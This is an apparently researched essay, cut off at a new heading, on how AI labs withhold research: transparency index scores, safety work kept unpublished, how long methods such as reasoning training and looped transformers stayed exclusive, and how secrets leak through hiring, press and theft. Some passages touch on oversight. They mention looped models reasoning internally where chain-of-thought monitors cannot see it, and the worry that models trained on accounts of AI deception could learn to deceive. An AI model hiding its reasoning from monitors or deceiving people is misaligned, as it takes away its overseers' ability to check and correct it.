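With made-up values of a = 0.8, c = 0.2 and k = 4, P is 0.59. If a quarter of four-author papers were joint, the ratio of actual to expected joint papers would be 0.42. Maganur and Kejriwal found ratios well below 1 in all the main subfields. This is weak evidence that the industry is closed, because researchers mostly write papers with colleagues in the same building, so the ratio would probably be below 1 in any field.

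So companies were publishing as large a share of AI preprints in 2025 as in 2021, even though OpenAI and Google became more secretive over that period. Daniel Zhang, who works on policy at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told Albergotti in 2024 that big technology companies were still publishing many papers, but that the papers were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work.

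A count of papers gives each one the same weight. If Google had withheld only *Attention Is All You Need* in 2017, its total for the year would have fallen by one. The GPT-4 report looks much like any other arXiv preprint, but OpenAI left the method out of it. OpenAI put its original GPT paper on its own website, so a search of journals and preprint servers could easily miss it. Publishing on company sites has since become common. Grasso mentions that people at Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, talk of the "blogification" of research, in which developers announce models in posts and technical reports and release the code or data separately.

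### Scoring what companies disclose

Transparency audits examine what companies disclose instead of counting disclosures. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the institute's annual AI Index, reports that industry built over 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025 and that the most capable models are now the least transparent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems.

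Researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 questions about its flagship model, each worth one point. Thirty-four questions cover the data, computing power and methods used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how the company distributes it and how people use it. The researchers ask each company for a report on its practices, score the answers, and let the company respond before finalizing the score. Only seven companies sent a report in 2025. For six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent.

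The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14 each. Mistral's score fell 37 points from 2024, Meta's fell 29 and OpenAI's fell 14. Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost six points or fewer.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) acknowledges that the researchers rewrote the questions and made several of them harder. They also scored a different group of companies. Only 30 per cent of the companies they contacted in 2025 agreed to send a report, down from 74 per cent in 2024. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, partly because they can disclose new facts in them.

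Better evidence comes from companies that stopped answering a question they had answered before. In 2024 AI21 Labs, the maker of Jamba, disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ operations. Wan and colleagues found that in 2025 it no longer gave a figure, although it had one of the three highest scores.

Only a few of the 100 questions bear on whether a company is hiding an algorithmic advance. These cover a detailed description of the architecture, the stages and objectives of training, data processing methods, and the code. Many of the others cover topics such as water use, licensing deals, bug bounties and whistleblower protection. A company could therefore publish a great deal and still keep its best method secret.

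The four questions on basic information about the model are more relevant here. *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney scored zero on all four. The models assessed were from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra in 2026 gives no reason to expect its newer models to score better.

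Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain nothing from a high one. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know what they are buying.

### What Chinese labs publish and what they keep

The index gives DeepSeek and Alibaba low scores of 32 and 26. Yet both let anyone download their models, and DeepSeek published a paper on how it trained R1, the model the researchers scored. A rival trying to build a better language model would learn far more from DeepSeek's paper and parameters than from IBM's answers about energy and water.

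The leading Chinese labs now publish far more about their architectures than the leading American labs do. Alibaba and Moonshot released models with their new hybrid designs and described how the layers work, and other developers were using Moonshot's design within months. Grasso notes that Chinese companies also publish more steadily than American ones. Across the field, including universities, the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

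Chinese labs are much less open about data. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, the index's best-known open-weight developers, averaged 30 points, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also offer models for download, averaged 81. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. If Patel and Han are right that better data explains most recent progress before reinforcement learning, even the most open of these developers may be withholding much of what makes their models good.

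Commercial interest probably explains some of the openness. A company whose models trail the leaders has less of an advantage to protect, and free downloads bring it users, reputation and improvements from outside. The same company might publish less if it took the lead. For now, a lab that doesn't know an American competitor's secret can start from a recent Chinese design instead of rediscovering every advance since 2017.

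### Why companies withhold, and why they still publish

OpenAI gave two reasons in the GPT-4 report, competition and safety, but didn't say how much each mattered. What companies withheld gives some indication. In 2019, when OpenAI was worried about misuse, it described its method but held back the trained model. In 2023 it sold access to the trained model and held back the method, as a company would if it were mainly worried about competitors. The safety argument still has some force, since publishing the method would let others build an equally capable model without safeguards. But competition is enough to explain why DeepMind would stop a paper that made Gemini look worse than GPT-4. Anthropic named competition as its reason for holding back capabilities research.

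Companies also have legal reasons not to publish. Fox Business points out that a developer that describes its training data in detail may help copyright holders sue it. Patents also offer less protection than in the drug industry, where a company can publish a discovery and still stop others from selling it. Grasso writes that the usual example is the transformer, which Google partly patented and the whole industry uses without paying. Writing a paper also takes time, and peer review can take months, by which time a startup may have moved on to its next model.

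The main argument for publishing used to be recruitment. Albergotti writes that for about a decade, technology companies drew academics away from universities with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Researchers who can't publish have little to show a future employer. One of the DeepMind scientists called a ban on publishing a "career killer", according to ITdaily, and some left because of the restrictions.

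A data firm called Zeki has since suggested that the tighter rules made it harder for DeepMind to attract and keep staff more generally. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Zeki had found DeepMind's balance of arrivals and departures worsened when the company introduced the rules. Where people went makes this explanation doubtful. Of those who had left in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic and 14 per cent to OpenAI, and neither company publishes its best methods. Another 21 per cent went to Meta. If most of them had wanted freedom to publish, more would presumably have gone to universities or open labs. Pay, shares and access to computing power could explain the moves just as well. Secrecy may put off some researchers without making it hard for a leading lab to hire.

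Companies also benefit when others publish. Josh Albrecht, of the AI startup Imbue, told Albergotti that most of the largest AI companies were building on work from Google or universities, and that the new secrecy was holding back academic research. Each company would like its rivals to publish while it keeps its own discoveries secret. No company gains much by being the first to publish more openly, so appeals to the common good are unlikely to change company policies.

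Publication also allows outside checking. Grasso writes that in 2015 Ioannidis was the first to point out publicly how little peer-reviewed research stood behind Theranos, a blood-testing company that reached a valuation of $9 billion and turned out to be a fraud. Ioannidis and his colleagues argue that papers let others repeat a method and discover its limits, though they accept that protecting a technology is a legitimate choice, Herald Business reports. AI companies are only partly comparable to Theranos, because customers can test a language model on their own work, which makes its abilities hard to fake. But customers can't check why the model works, or whether a new method is responsible for an improvement.

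### Safety research that stays inside

Anthropic's distinction between safety and capabilities suggests that labs have less reason to hide safety research, but they still hide some of it. The 2025 post *On closed-door AI safety research* has the fullest collection of evidence, including answers from current and former staff at the large labs. Most of the evidence is individual impressions, which conflict.

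Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, but that "most of the work which is done isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that it did publish most of its work on the most serious risks, but added that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks on several projects. A former policy researcher said that approval to publish had become harder to get, particularly for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution.

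A prominent Anthropic researcher said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if that hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. More recently, another researcher there said that colleagues were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it.

The post calls deliberate withholding for commercial advantage "safety hoarding" and suggests several motives. A lab might want to be the only one with a reputation for safe models, or to be ready before its rivals if governments tighten the rules. It might also keep quiet about a safety technique that costs too much to use, to avoid criticism for not using it. There is a precedent in the self-driving car industry, where company employees interviewed for a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues treated safety knowledge as a competitive asset,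 which made them reluctant to share crash data.

No comparable study exists for AI labs, and *On closed-door AI safety research* itself concludes that ordinary explanations probably account for most of the unpublished work. Researchers are busy, and much safety work consists of engineering improvements too small for a paper. Some results are better kept private, such as a reliable way to get round the safeguards of a model already on sale. There is also a worry that a future model trained on papers describing AI systems deceiving people might become more likely to do so.

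Labs can also share work with each other without publishing it. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances unique to the most powerful models. It is unclear how binding the agreement is, or whether it covers methods of making models safer. A former OpenAI employee told the post's author that breakthroughs also tend to spread through conversation among staff, which favours labs in the same city.

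A lab that wants to publish safety research but withhold capabilities research also has to tell them apart. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a way to make models do what people want, and its developers published it as safety research. But it also made OpenAI's InstructGPT much better at following instructions, and it turned language models into chatbots that millions of people would pay for. A lab that made a similar discovery today could reasonably classify it as either safety or capabilities research, and that choice would determine whether the lab published it.

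## Methods that AI labs withheld, and how long they stayed exclusive

OpenAI has withheld details of many of its methods, but outsiders now know enough about three of them to work out how long each stayed secret. GPT-4 reportedly divides its work among specialised sub-networks. OpenAI's reasoning models learned by a kind of trial and error that the company had tested for more than a year before announcing it. Astra reportedly runs text through the same layers more than once. All three built on published research, and their periods of exclusivity range from zero to about 18 months.

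### GPT-4's mixture of experts

In an ordinary transformer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network in each layer, and these networks hold most of the model's parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single network with several, the experts, and adds a small router that decides which of them will process each token. The router gives every expert a score, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer runs only the experts with the largest weights:

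y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's list of numbers, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is its weight, which is zero for every expert the router leaves out. Suppose a layer has eight experts and runs two per token. If the two largest weights are 0.6 for the third expert and 0.2 for the seventh, the layer rescales them to 0.75 and 0.25 and mixes those two outputs. It stores the other six experts but doesn't run them for that token, so a company can train a model with many more parameters for the same compute.

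Routing tokens to experts is hard to get working in a large model. If the router happens to send more tokens to one expert early on, that expert gets more training and improves, and the router then sends it even more tokens, so designers add a penalty for uneven use. The experts also sit on different chips, so tokens have to be sent between chips in every layer.

Robert Jacobs, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described mixtures of experts in 1991. Google's researchers later did most of the scaling and published their work. In January 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues put experts between the layers of an LSTM. GShard, a translation model from June 2020, put them in a transformer with 600 billion parameters, and the Switch Transformer of January 2021 had 1.6 trillion. In December 2021, Google described GLaM, which had 1.2 trillion parameters but used only 97 billion for each token. It beat GPT-3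 on average across 29 tests and took about a third as much energy to train.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without describing its architecture. In June the programmer George Hotz said on the podcast Latent Space that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that it had 120 layers, 16 experts with about 111 billion parameters each, two of them used per token, and about 55 billion parameters used for every token. The accounts differ on the number of experts, but their parameter totals are close, at 1.76 and 1.83 trillion.

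SemiAnalysis's figures are also consistent with each other. The two experts and the shared part used for each token total 277 billion parameters. With the reported 13 trillion training tokens, the 6ND rule gives 2.16 × 10²⁵ operations, and SemiAnalysis reported 2.15 × 10²⁵. This doesn't show that the figures are true, since anyone inventing them could have used the same rule. Better support came in March 2024, when NVIDIA's chief executive said in a keynote that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed GPT-4's design, though the open-weight models it released in August 2025 are mixtures of experts.

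OpenAI says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model, as reported, OpenAI had been using the method for at least 15 months when the French startup Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B on 8 December 2023. Mixtral was the first strong mixture-of-experts language model that anyone could download, and it came out just under nine months after GPT-4. It has 47 billion parameters, uses 13 billion for each token, and matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most tests.

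Mixtral was still much weaker than GPT-4. An open mixture of experts had clearly reached GPT-4's level by December 2024, when DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, 21 months after GPT-4. Much of that delay was due to money, data and engineering. Google knew more about mixtures of experts than anyone, yet it took almost nine months after GPT-4's release to announce a model that it said beat GPT-4. Knowing how OpenAI had arranged the parameters would not have helped Google much, because Google had largely developed the principle itself.

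### Training models to reason

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Ordinary language models already did better when users asked them to reason step by step. OpenAI's advance was to train a model to write chains of thought that lead to correct answers, using reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check.

The model attempts a problem several times. A program checks each final answer, and training makes the working that led to right answers more likely and the working that led to wrong answers less likely. Nobody has to grade the steps, but the questions need answers that a program can check, such as a number in a maths problem or code that must pass a set of tests.

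Several ingredients were public by May 2023. In March 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, in which a model writes out reasoning, keeps the attempts that end in the correct answer, trains on them and starts again. In May 2023, OpenAI published a study in which a second model graded each step of a mathematical argument. But nobody had publicly shown that this kind of training would keep improving models as a company used more compute.

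OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that this discovery came in mid-2023, when a research project named RLSlow produced the first results that made the company confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models.

The press reported hints of the work well before OpenAI announced it. In November 2023, Reuters and The Information reported on an internal project called Q*, which could solve school-level maths problems and had alarmed some staff. In July 2024, Reuters reported on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry. None of these reports explained the method, and Pachocki's essay doesn't say how Q* was related to RLSlow.

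OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. In the announcement, the company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that results improved with more training and more time spent on each answer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, the full o1 model answered 74 per cent of the questions correctly on a single attempt, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's best earlier model. OpenAI withheld the algorithm, the training questions and the model's size, and hid the raw chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main reason for hiding it was to avoid pressure to make that text look good, and a secondary one was to prevent distillation.

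### DeepSeek's public version

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its parameters and a paper on the method. In the paper's most revealing experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a base model that had only learned to predict text and trained it by reinforcement learning, without first showing it any worked solutions. DeepSeek used simple rules to reward the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places.

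For each question, the model wrote a group of attempts. The training procedure scored attempt i by comparing its reward rᵢ with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, and we count only the reward for correctness, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then shifts the parameters towards the four right attempts and, less strongly, away from each of the twelve wrong ones. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so training needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

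R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 per cent to 71.0 per cent over the training run. It reached 86.7 per cent when its most common answer from 64 attempts at each question was used. On the same two measures, o1 scored 74.4 and 83.3 per cent. R1-Zero's written reasoning also grew longer during training, although it was not rewarded for length. Its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand worked examples and added further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on single attempts, against 79.2 per cent for the then-current version of o1.

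DeepSeek withheld its training data and code, but it described its method well enough for others to use it. Within days, a Berkeley group reproduced the basic effect in a small model playing an arithmetic game, for about $30.

### Eighteen months or four

OpenAI had the method for about 18 months before the public did, counting from its first convincing results to the release of R1. Once o1-preview had shown everyone that the approach worked, a public equivalent took 130 days to appear.

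The contrast suggests that the announcement itself revealed a lot. OpenAI hadn't published the method, but rivals no longer had to wonder whether reinforcement learning on chains of thought was worth a large budget. DeepSeek previewed its model ten weeks after o1-preview, and Alibaba, Google and Moonshot presented reasoning models within about four months.

Some of them had probably started earlier, though. DeepSeek published the group-scoring rule in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and used it to train a small maths model, with modest gains. Ten weeks is also very little time to choose a method, build the software, and train and test a large model. If DeepSeek had already done most of this, a public version might have appeared in 2025 even if OpenAI had said nothing. We can't tell from the dates which explanation is right, and most likely both are partly true.

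Pachocki describes new algorithms largely as discoveries that labs make on the way to larger scale. If so, any rival that reaches a similar scale will probably find similar algorithms. DeepSeek fits this only partly, since it had far less hardware than OpenAI.

### What is known about Astra's design

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an innovative technique, recurrent depth (also called looping), had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Some safety researchers worry that people will find it harder to monitor a model that does more of its reasoning internally, between written words.

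Pachocki replied on social media that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth means the number of layers a token goes through before the model writes the next token, counting repeats. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network whose middle two layers run three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which makes the depth eight.

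OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn Pachocki's statement into a number without relying on another leak. If SemiAnalysis was right that GPT-4 has 120 layers, Astra's depth is at most 240. Both a model with 80 layers that all run three times and one with 240 separate layers and no looping would fit that limit. Soon after the release, Raschka thought it highly likely that Astra used looping, but cautioned that this was still a rumour without official confirmation.

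Hashim noted that Pachocki had not denied using recurrence. According to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited how far it used the looped design, which comes close to admitting that it used recurrence. Pachocki also promised more details of the architecture later.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, doesn't mention the model's architecture. By October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* treated Astra's looped design as fact. A month later, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which studied the effects of architecture among other things. Its summary reports that some architectural changes help models reason without written steps, but doesn't name any model.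 *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), published on 5 December, cited that study but still said only that Astra was "reportedly" a looped transformer.

### How a looped transformer works

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small Chinese model from July 2026, is a simple example that anyone can download. It has 22 transformer blocks, each with its own parameters. Text goes through all 22 in order, and the output of the last block then goes back through all 22 before the model predicts the next token. Each token therefore goes through 44 blocks, although the model stores only 22.

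A looped transformer applies the same parameters to each token repeatedly, whereas an LSTM carries a memory from word to word. Tokens in a looped transformer still exchange information through attention, so a GPU can process a whole training text in parallel.

Looping saves storage but not computation. As Raschka explains, two passes through 22 blocks take about as much computation as one pass through 44 separate blocks. They also need an equally large KV cache, because each pass produces its own keys and values. The Nanbeige team tried sharing one cache between the passes, which halved the cache's size but made the model worse. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that two passes gave the best trade-off. Further passes helped only a little and made training slower and less stable.

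### The published work behind it

Google researchers had published the idea in *Universal Transformers* in July 2018. Two of the paper's five authors, Uszkoreit and Kaiser, had worked on the original transformer. The model applied a single block repeatedly, and the number of passes could vary by word. After each pass, a small trained function produced a halting probability for each word, and the model stopped processing a word once the sum of its probabilities crossed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.99 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25, for example, a word would get three passes. The model beat an ordinary transformer by 0.9 BLEU on English–German translation.

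Few developers of large models adopted looping. According to *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the main reason was that a model with N times as many parameters usually did better than one that looped N times, when both used N times the compute.

Interest revived in February 2025, when Jonas Geiping and colleagues published Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model trained on 800 billion tokens, along with its code and data. It has two opening blocks, four blocks that repeat, and two closing blocks. The researchers randomly varied the number of passes through the repeating blocks during training, so that users could later choose 8, 32 or 64. Scores on common-sense questions stopped improving after about eight passes, while scores on maths and programming kept rising.

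Mixture-of-Recursions followed in July 2025. It uses a router, as a mixture of experts does, but to decide how many passes each token gets. An ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size tested, 135 million parameters, but the looped design matched and often beat it at larger sizes. In October 2025 ByteDance released Ouro, whose larger version runs its 48 blocks four times.

By the summer of 2026 there was a sizeable literature on looped models. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 33 papers into a Huginn family and an Ouro family. Its cut-off date was 24 July, more than five weeks before the report about Astra. Also in July, Gao and colleagues released Loopie, a looped mixture of experts with 20 billion parameters that clearly outperformed ordinary transformers trained with the same compute.

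### How much looping seems to be worth

Looping mostly helps with problems that take several steps. Huang and colleagues trained three networks on the same 336 billion tokens. The first had 28 layers and ran each once. The second also had 28 layers but ran the middle 12 eight times, for a depth of 112. The third had 112 separate layers and about four times as many parameters as each of the others.

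| Test (score in per cent) | 28 layers, one pass | 28 layers, looped to a depth of 112 | 112 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 29.1 | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| Harder maths (MATH500) | 12.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 25.2 | 28.6 | 38.8 |

The looped network closed 94 per cent of the gap between the other two networks in school maths, but only a quarter of it in trivia. That makes sense, because facts have to be stored in parameters and looping adds none.

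For a company with thousands of chips, the more important comparison is at equal training compute. Raschka describes SMELT, a September 2026 study that ran the middle half of a model's blocks twice and made the layers narrower to offset the added compute. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8 to 18 per cent less training compute to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.07 to 1.22. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated for the whole field, this equals three to ten weeks of progress. By comparison, the lowest estimate of the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM was about 7.

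Not every looped design saves even that much. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a looped model of 1.4 billion parameters with an ordinary one of 3.9 billion that needs the same compute to run. The looped model came close on reasoning and reading but cost 1.4 times as much to train. Looping may appeal mainly because a model with fewer parameters takes less memory, which makes it cheaper to offer to customers.

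OpenAI may have a better version than any of these, and the gain may grow at its scale. When Huang and colleagues looped only the middle layers instead of the whole network, at the same depth, the score on the harder maths test rose from 20.8 to 32.8. A rival who knows only that Astra uses looping would still have to find the best arrangement. But Raschka suspects that Astra's strength comes mainly from better training recipes and data, and that The Information overestimated looping's contribution. If so, the leak revealed only a minor method, and OpenAI's most valuable ones are still secret.

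### Open versions since Astra

Academic groups have continued to release looped models openly. *ARLoop* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a looped model with 1.2 billion parameters, released in November with its training code, data-processing code and intermediate versions. Each layer uses attention to choose which earlier layers' results to build on, a technique that Moonshot's Kimi team had published that year for ordinary transformers. With three passes and 500 billion training tokens, the model beat the much larger Huginn on every test. Yao and colleagues note that until then Huginn had been the only looped language model with fully public training materials. For many of the others, only the parameters were available, or nothing at all.

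Looping was never exclusive to OpenAI, because a working public version existed 19 months before Astra's release. But these public models are all far smaller than the leading models, and none shows how OpenAI built Astra. Only OpenAI's recipe for a very large looped model could still be exclusive, and no public looped model of similar strength was known three months after Astra's release.

### The secrets that nobody has found

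These cases may underestimate how long secrets last, because they include only secrets that have come out. Suppose labs adopted ten important methods in January 2024, and outsiders match five of them after six months and the other five after four years. A researcher looking back in December 2026 would see only the first five and estimate an average of six months, although the average for all ten is 27 months.

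Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a survival study. They record those patients as having lived at least that long, and standard statistical methods can then correct the estimate. But these methods require a list of all the patients, and nobody outside the labs has a list of all the secrets. Even a secret that a company has hinted at is hard to use. For instance, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has since published an equivalent of the undisclosed architectural changes in Gemini 3 Pro.

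Uncertainty about the start dates also probably makes the exclusivity periods look too short, because later disclosures can reveal earlier work but rarely show that a lab started later than everyone thought. In early 2025, the exclusivity period for reasoning models was four months if counted from o1-preview, or 14 months if counted from the Q* reports. Pachocki's essay of September 2026 raised the estimate to about 18 months.

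Other biases push the opposite way. If several labs find the same method within weeks of each other and none mentions it, nobody counts it as a secret that lasted a few weeks. Famous cases also tend to involve large gains, which outsiders notice and try hard to match. Users can see a reasoning model pause before it answers, but a better way of filtering training text leaves no such sign, so methods of that kind may well stay exclusive for longer. The 18 months for reasoning models is therefore better evidence of how long a lab can keep a method exclusive than of how long labs typically do.

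### Dates and exclusivity periods

In this table, "confirmed" means that the developer stated the date or released the model on that date. "Reported" means that the entry depends on press accounts or unnamed sources.

| | Mixture of experts in GPT-4 | Reasoning models | Looping in Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public forerunner | GShard, June 2020 (confirmed) | STaR, March 2022 (confirmed) | Universal Transformers, July 2018 (confirmed) |
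| OpenAI's first known use | by August 2022 (date confirmed, design reported) | mid-2023 (confirmed in 2026) | unknown |
| Outsiders first hear of it | June 2023 (reported) | November 2023 (reported); September 2024 (confirmed) | 1 September 2026 (reported) |
| OpenAI's first release | 14 March 2023 (confirmed) | 12 September 2024 (confirmed) | 3 September 2026 (date confirmed, design reported) |
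| First working public equivalent | Mixtral, 8 December 2023 (confirmed) | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 (confirmed) | Huginn, February 2025 (confirmed) |
| Public model of similar strength using the method | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024, at the latest (confirmed) | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 (confirmed) | none known by 5 December 2026 |
| Exclusivity from first known use | at least 15 months (reported) | about 18 months (confirmed) | none |
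| Exclusivity from release | just under 9 months (reported) | just over 4 months (confirmed) | none |

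## How research secrets leave a lab

OpenAI kept its method for training reasoning models exclusive for about 18 months, while the press reported Astra's looped design two days before the model came out. Secrets leave a lab when staff change jobs, talk to reporters or copy files. Outsiders can also learn from the product by measuring it or using it to train their own models, but only theft can give them everything.

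| Route | Idea | Working recipe | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who change employers | yes | the parts they remember | no |
| Leaks to the press | yes | rarely | no |
| Theft of files | yes | yes | yes |
| Inference from the product | sometimes | no | a few of its dimensions |
| Distillation | no | no | an imitation of its behaviour |

### Short ideas and long recipes

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that many of the industry's algorithmic secrets were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding. The sum is plausible, because on a training run that costs $1 billion, a change that achieves the same performance with about 10% less compute saves about $100 million.

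DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) contains an idea of about that length. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a single running list of numbers. An alternative called hyper-connections keeps several such lists and mixes them at every layer with a small learned table. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many of these layers. If the mixing enlarged the numbers by 10 per cent at each of 60 layers, for example, it would enlarge them about 300-fold. To prevent this, DeepSeek allowed no negative entries in the table and made every row and column add up to 1, so that mixing can redistribute the numbers but not amplify them.

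An engineer could carry that remedy to another company in her head, but the recipe around it is much bigger. To enforce the rule, the program makes every entry positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. DeepSeek wrote special code to limit the time and memory this takes, and more for its new attention layers and mixture of experts. It trained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, then trained separate specialists in areas such as maths and coding and combined them into one model. The model uses 49 billion parameters per token, so the 6ND rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for the main run, which would take one H100 about 300 years at full speed.

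A leaked idea most helps the labs just behind the leader, because they already have the chips, the data and a working pipeline to try it in.

### Staff who change employers

People who change jobs take their ideas with them, along with knowledge of which experiments failed, which settings matter and which published papers to ignore. Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. They started the company in 2021 and had trained a 52-billion-parameter model by the end of that year. OpenAI had published GPT-3's design, so they needed no secret to begin, but their experience must have saved them a good deal of trial and error. Researchers still often move between direct competitors, including from DeepMind to Anthropic.

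In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI under trade-secret law, alleging that OpenAI had poached xAI's engineers to obtain source code and other confidential information about the chatbot Grok. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because xAI had alleged nothing about the conduct of OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to amend it.

The revised complaint centred on Xuechen Li, an engineer who gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed the complaint permanently on 15 June. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misuse trade secrets or that he disclosed any in his presentation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* explains that asking a candidate about past work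 doesn't count as inducing him to reveal secrets. xAI has sued Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

Lin's decision shows how hard it is for a lab to use the courts against a rival that hires its researchers and asks them what they have worked on. She ruled on whether xAI had a case against OpenAI, so her decision doesn't settle whether any former employee took files.

### Leaks to the press

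A reporter usually learns a fact about a model but not how to build it. The reports on GPT-4's experts and Astra's loops showed rivals which published research deserved another look, but not how to train such models at full size. Rivals also can't be sure that a leak is accurate. For example, the two accounts of GPT-4 gave different numbers of experts.

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a document about safety preparations that he had shared with outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. If that is right, OpenAI treated an ordinary way for researchers to have their work checked as a leak.

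### The theft of Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving, he downloaded the files to his own computer. The indictment cited more than 1,000 files. They described Google's AI chips, a networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

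Ding took part of the recipe, the engineering that lets a company train models at full scale. The description includes no model architecture or parameters. To show what he wanted the engineering for, prosecutors used his sales pitch for Zhisuan, a company he had started in China. In a November 2023 document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and said it just needed to "replicate and upgrade it".

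In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, but the theft convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

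Ding copied a great deal of material and left a trail, but he was still working at Google seven months after his last upload. Someone who wanted a secret that fits in a few lines of code, like those Amodei describes, could memorise it without copying any files. We therefore learn from court cases mostly about thefts of large recipes and very little about thefts of ideas.

A trained model can also leak as a file. In March 2023, someone posted the parameters of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers.

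### What outsiders can work out from the product

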